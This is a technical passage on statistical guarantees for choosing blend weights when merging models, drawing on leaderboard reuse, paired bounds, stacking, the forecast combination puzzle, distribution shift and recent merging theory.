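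*The Ladder* (2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine learning competitions. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1, there can be at most 20 improvements, so competitors learn little about the held-out examples however many entries they submit. The paper adds that analysts who only check whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best in effect follow this rule, which may explain why reusing held-out data often does less harm than theory allows.

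In a proof for k models and n examples, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets the margin, the improvement required to accept a new model, at (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 21 blends and 1,000 examples this is about 0.2, larger than almost any gain from blending. A smaller margin, such as one standard error of the difference between two blends, lacks the proof's guarantee but would still reject many blends that win by chance. The greedy soup has no margin, since it accepts a new model even when accuracy stays the same.

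### Comparing a blend with keeping the original

The developer usually wants to know whether the blend is better than the model it would replace. Both models answer the same questions, and questions on which they give the same answer add nothing to the difference between their scores. *HR-Merge* uses this to prove a tighter bound. Its method starts from a merge of models fine-tuned for different tasks and adds a correction for the tasks that lost the most accuracy. It chooses the strength of the correction on validation data.

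Let ρ̂ be the share of the n validation examples on which the chosen model and the original disagree, and let M be the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's accuracy on new data is no more than

ε = √(2ρ̂·L/(n − 1)) + 14L/(3(n − 1)), where L = ln(2M/δ),

below the original's. The table compares the bounds for 21 candidates, 95% confidence and models that disagree on 5% of examples.

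| Examples | Hoeffding, one score (points) | Hoeffding, difference between two scores (points) | Paired bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The proof depends on the zero-strength candidate described in the first section, which keeps the measured difference from being negative. Someone blending two models should therefore always include ν = 0 and ν = 1 among the candidates. In the paper's experiments, the search returned the starting merge unchanged in four of nine image settings when that merge came from TIES, a method that discards small and conflicting parameter changes.

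The theorem assumes that validation and new examples come from the same distribution, and that the data that influenced the correction are separate from the data used to choose its strength. The paper's own runs violate the second assumption because they use one validation set for both purposes.

Even without that problem, the bound would be too loose to certify the results. It allows a loss of 8 to 16 points, more than any gain the researchers measured. It is loose partly because they count 18,900 candidates and partly because some tasks have very few validation images. When one of 14 tasks has 102 images, the bound's second term alone is about 75 points for that task.

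A plain blend of two finished models fits the theorem better. If neither model's training used the reference examples, the line between the models is fixed before the search starts, and the search may need only 21 candidates. With 10,000 examples, the developer could then be fairly sure of losing no more than about a point.

The chosen models did much better than the bound guarantees. In the nine settings the researchers tested in detail, *HR-Merge* was right on 64% to 73% of the test images where it and its starting merge disagreed. The gain came mostly from a few tasks, above all reading house numbers. Without that task, the result was no longer significant in the three settings with eight tasks, and the starting merge did better in two of the settings with 20 tasks.

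The researchers also tested the smallest of their image models with less validation data. With half the data, the average gain was at most 0.05 points below the gain with all of it. With a quarter, the gain held up for 8 and 20 tasks but fell to 60% of the full-data gain for 14 tasks. With a tenth, the gain shrank and varied between samples, and in one case the search kept the starting merge. No run did worse than the starting merge.

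One of their control experiments shows how chance can mislead a fine search. They retuned the scale of a merge around its existing value of 1.90. A scale of 1.95 scored 0.01 points higher than 1.90 on the validation data (96.89 against 96.88) but 0.09 points lower on the test data (95.78 against 95.87).

### Equal weights in older statistics

Statisticians faced the same choice long before anyone blended neural networks. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, criticised the usual practice of testing several prediction methods on held-out data and keeping the best, which the paper calls "winner-takes-all". Stacking, the alternative, works as follows:

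1. Set aside part of the data and train each method on the rest.
2. Record each method's guesses for the examples set aside, together with the correct answers.
3. Repeat this with other parts of the data.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the correct answer from the methods' guesses.
5. Retrain the methods on all the data and combine their guesses with that rule.

A later version uses least squares to fit one non-negative coefficient per method. Choosing between A and B corresponds to winner-takes-all, and searching over ν corresponds to stacking. The search is simpler because A and B are already trained and don't need retraining for each part of the data.

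Juditsky and Nemirovski (2000), in *Functional Aggregation for Nonparametric Regression*, asked how much data it takes to find a nearly optimal average of M given functions. They observe N noisy values of an unknown function and measure squared error. For M > 2, their method's expected error is above that of the best weighted average by at most

8·√(2e·ln M)·B(2B + σ)/√N,

where B limits the size of the functions' values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number of functions hardly matters, because it enters only through the square root of its logarithm. The constant is large, though. With three functions and B = σ = 1, the bound is about 59/√N and falls below 0.1 only after some 340,000 observations. They also show that no method can improve much on this rate in the worst case.

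When the collection of models is small, the error can shrink faster as the held-out sample grows. *Linear and convex aggregation of density estimators* fits the weights on a validation sample of ℓ examples and gets an error term proportional to M/ℓ for M estimators, the same form as the k/(2n) derived above. According to *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* (2026), Tsybakov established in 2003 the best possible worst-case rates for matching the best single model, the best weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to one, and the best unrestricted combination.

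These results concern averages of outputs. The squared error of such an average is a convex quadratic in the mixing weight, whatever the models are. When the model weights are blended instead, the loss may not be convex, and a loss barrier between the models would invalidate any rate that relies on convexity. The Hoeffding and paired bounds still apply because they treat each blend as another model. The older rates are still a reasonable guide for models fine-tuned from the same starting point, since a blend of such models behaves much like an ensemble.

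Economists often average several forecasts of the same quantity, and they have repeatedly found that equal weights beat tuned, supposedly "optimal" ones, a result called the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Stock and Watson's 2004 finding that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

The standard explanation is the sampling error described above. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes studies in which the estimated weight was often further from the true optimum than an equal weight was. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, adds that this explanation also requires the possible gain to be small, and cites work by Elliott showing that it often is. Both conditions hold when the models are about equally good, as in the bottom rows of the table above.

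*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) explains why it is hard to tell whether estimated weights beat equal ones. In the usual tests of forecast accuracy, error in the estimated weights has no first-order effect on the result. This seems to be because the loss is a parabola in the weight and is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the weight barely changes the loss. Chance differences between the underlying forecasts can easily hide so small an effect. *The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes training a neural network on simulated series to estimate the best weights.

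*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that equal weighting does well on average but has no limit on its worst case. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its recent error lowered the mean error and cut the worst-case figure from 9.7% to 2.8%. These weights were nearly equal except where one forecast was clearly better.

A developer choosing ν can apply the same idea by moving only part of the way from 0.5 to the tuned weight. The best fraction to move is n/(n + n₀), where n₀ is the break-even number of examples. With n = n₀ = 100 in the earlier example, moving halfway gives an expected excess loss of 0.003, compared with 0.006 for either the tuned weight or the equal one. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because n₀ depends on the true difference between the models' losses, so the developer knows it only roughly.

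Equal weights are not always the right point to shrink towards. Vassend found that stacking performs poorly on small samples even with a penalty on the mixing weights. Vassend's method instead shrinks them towards values that favour models with low optimism (a small gap between training loss and loss on new data), and in a regression experiment this predicted much better than shrinking them towards equality. The difference arises because the models there are scored on their own training data, whereas the loss on a proper reference set already shows which models have overfitted.

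### When the new data differ in kind

Suppose that the best weight is ν_ref on the distribution that supplied the reference set and ν_target on the data the model will meet. With the same curvature on both, the expected excess loss on the target data is

½c(ν_ref − ν_target)² + s²/(2cn).

More examples shrink only the second term. In the CLIP experiments, the best weight was between 0.6 and 0.7 on ImageNet and about 0.35 on the shifted test sets, a difference of about 0.3. With c = 0.8, this makes the first term 0.036. An equal blend, which needs no tuning, is only 0.15 from the best weight on the shifted test sets, so its excess loss is 0.009, a quarter as much.

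The break-even formula also implies that a reference set from the target distribution is better than an unlimited one from the wrong distribution if it has more than s²/(c²(ν_ref − ν_target)²) examples. With s = 1, that is about 17, though the exact number depends on the assumed values of s and c. A few dozen labelled examples of the data the model will face can therefore be more useful than thousands of more convenient examples from another distribution.

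If the reference set mixes the two kinds of data equally and the loss has the same curvature on both, the mixing weight with the lowest average loss is halfway between the two optima. Its excess loss is 0.009 on each kind of data. The weights chosen on C-Eval did as well on other benchmarks, but the two checkpoints were so similar that most weights would have worked.

Forecasters call this problem a structural break, a lasting change in how the data arise. After a break, even a weight estimated precisely from past data can be out of date. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites work by Hendry and Clements showing that, when all the models are imperfect and breaks occur, estimated optimal weights may do worse than a simple average.

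The Hoeffding and paired bounds both assume that the held-out sample and the new data come from the same distribution. When they don't, the bounds fail and the scores don't show it. *HR-Merge* acknowledges that this assumption holds only approximately when a benchmark takes its validation set from the training data and publishes the test set separately. It also reports that the standard evaluation folder for DTD, a collection of texture photographs, reused training images, so the researchers switched to the official test split.

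### What theories of merging predict

Recent theories try to predict from the models' training whether a merge will work on new data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, bound how far a merged model's loss on new data can exceed the lowest possible training loss. For N fine-tuned models with shares νᵢ that add up to one, the bound is

8(Λ + 1)η²·Σᵢ νᵢKᵢ(σᵢ² + 3bᵢζᵢ²)/nᵢ + (2C + 1)·[χ²·Σᵢ νᵢζᵢ² + (χ² + 1)·ε].

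Model i trains for Kᵢ steps on nᵢ examples in batches of bᵢ, with learning rate η. σᵢ² measures the noise in its gradients, and ζᵢ² bounds how far its task's gradient can differ from the average over tasks. Λ bounds how fast gradients change, χ² measures how unequal the shares are, and ε bounds the squared gradient of the training loss at the merged model. The constant C comes from assuming that a small gradient at the merged model implies a training loss close to the minimum. That assumption is plausible near a good pre-trained model but would fail on top of a loss barrier, where the gradient is also zero.

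The bound treats the shares as given, so it leaves out the error from choosing them on a reference set. It is also little help in deciding when to keep an original model. For two models, χ² is (½ − ν)²·[1/(1 − ν)² + 1/ν²], which is 0 at ν = 0.5, 0.15 at ν = 0.375 and 16 at ν = 0.1. It grows without limit as ν approaches 0, even though the blend approaches model A, whose loss is finite.

Li and colleagues emphasise a different prediction, that the merged model's performance should rise and then fall with more fine-tuning steps, because extra steps lower each model's training error but make the merged model more sensitive to its particular training examples. They tested this by merging image models fine-tuned for 1,000 to 4,000 steps, using 15 random groups drawn from 20 tasks. Over that range, performance rose steadily for some networks and fell steadily for others. They count both results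 as confirmation, because the range may lie before or after a given network's optimum. With only four step counts, the prediction is hard to refute, since rising, falling and hump-shaped curves all fit it.

Their explanation also has a mathematical problem. They attribute the harm from long training to the first term, which contains η²Kᵢ, but the bound on ε assumes a learning rate of √(N/K). If every model trains for K steps, η²K equals N and the first term stops growing. Part of ε grows instead, in proportion to ζ²(K − 1), although they describe ε as shrinking with K. The trade-off remains, but it comes from the difference between tasks.

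*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) also supports the practical warning, reporting that overtraining the individual models harms merging. The study retuned the merging settings on held-out data for every training length and random seed, so a badly chosen scale is unlikely to explain the harm.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2025), in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, start from a predictor that picks one of the fine-tuned models at random, using model j with probability βⱼ. Its expected loss is exactly the weighted average of the models' losses. They split this into each model's loss on its own task and a "cross-task heterogeneity" term,

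H = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢβⱼ·(loss of model j on task i − loss of model j on task j),

where αᵢ is the importance of task i. For example, suppose model A has a loss of 0.3 on its own task and 0.9 on B's, and model B has 0.4 on its own and 0.8 on A's. With equal weights, the average loss on their own tasks is 0.35 and H is 0.25, for a total of 0.60. The rest of their bound is smaller when the models generalise well on their own tasks and sit in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss.

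Dalili and Mahdavi go from the random predictor to one merged model by treating the network's output as linear in its parameters near the pre-trained model. Under that approximation, a blend equals an ensemble of the two models' outputs, and its loss cannot exceed the weighted average of their losses. The theory explains why merging similar models is fairly safe, but it does not predict when a blend beats both originals, because a weighted average of two losses is never below the smaller one.

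SAMerging adjusts each layer's coefficients until the merged model's output probabilities match those of each fine-tuned model on its own task, while favouring flat regions of the loss. It needs as few as 16 unlabelled examples per task. Matching a set of probabilities probably provides more information per example than matching one correct label, which would reduce s. But the method copies the fine-tuned models' mistakes as well as their skills, and detecting those mistakes on the new data would require labelled examples.
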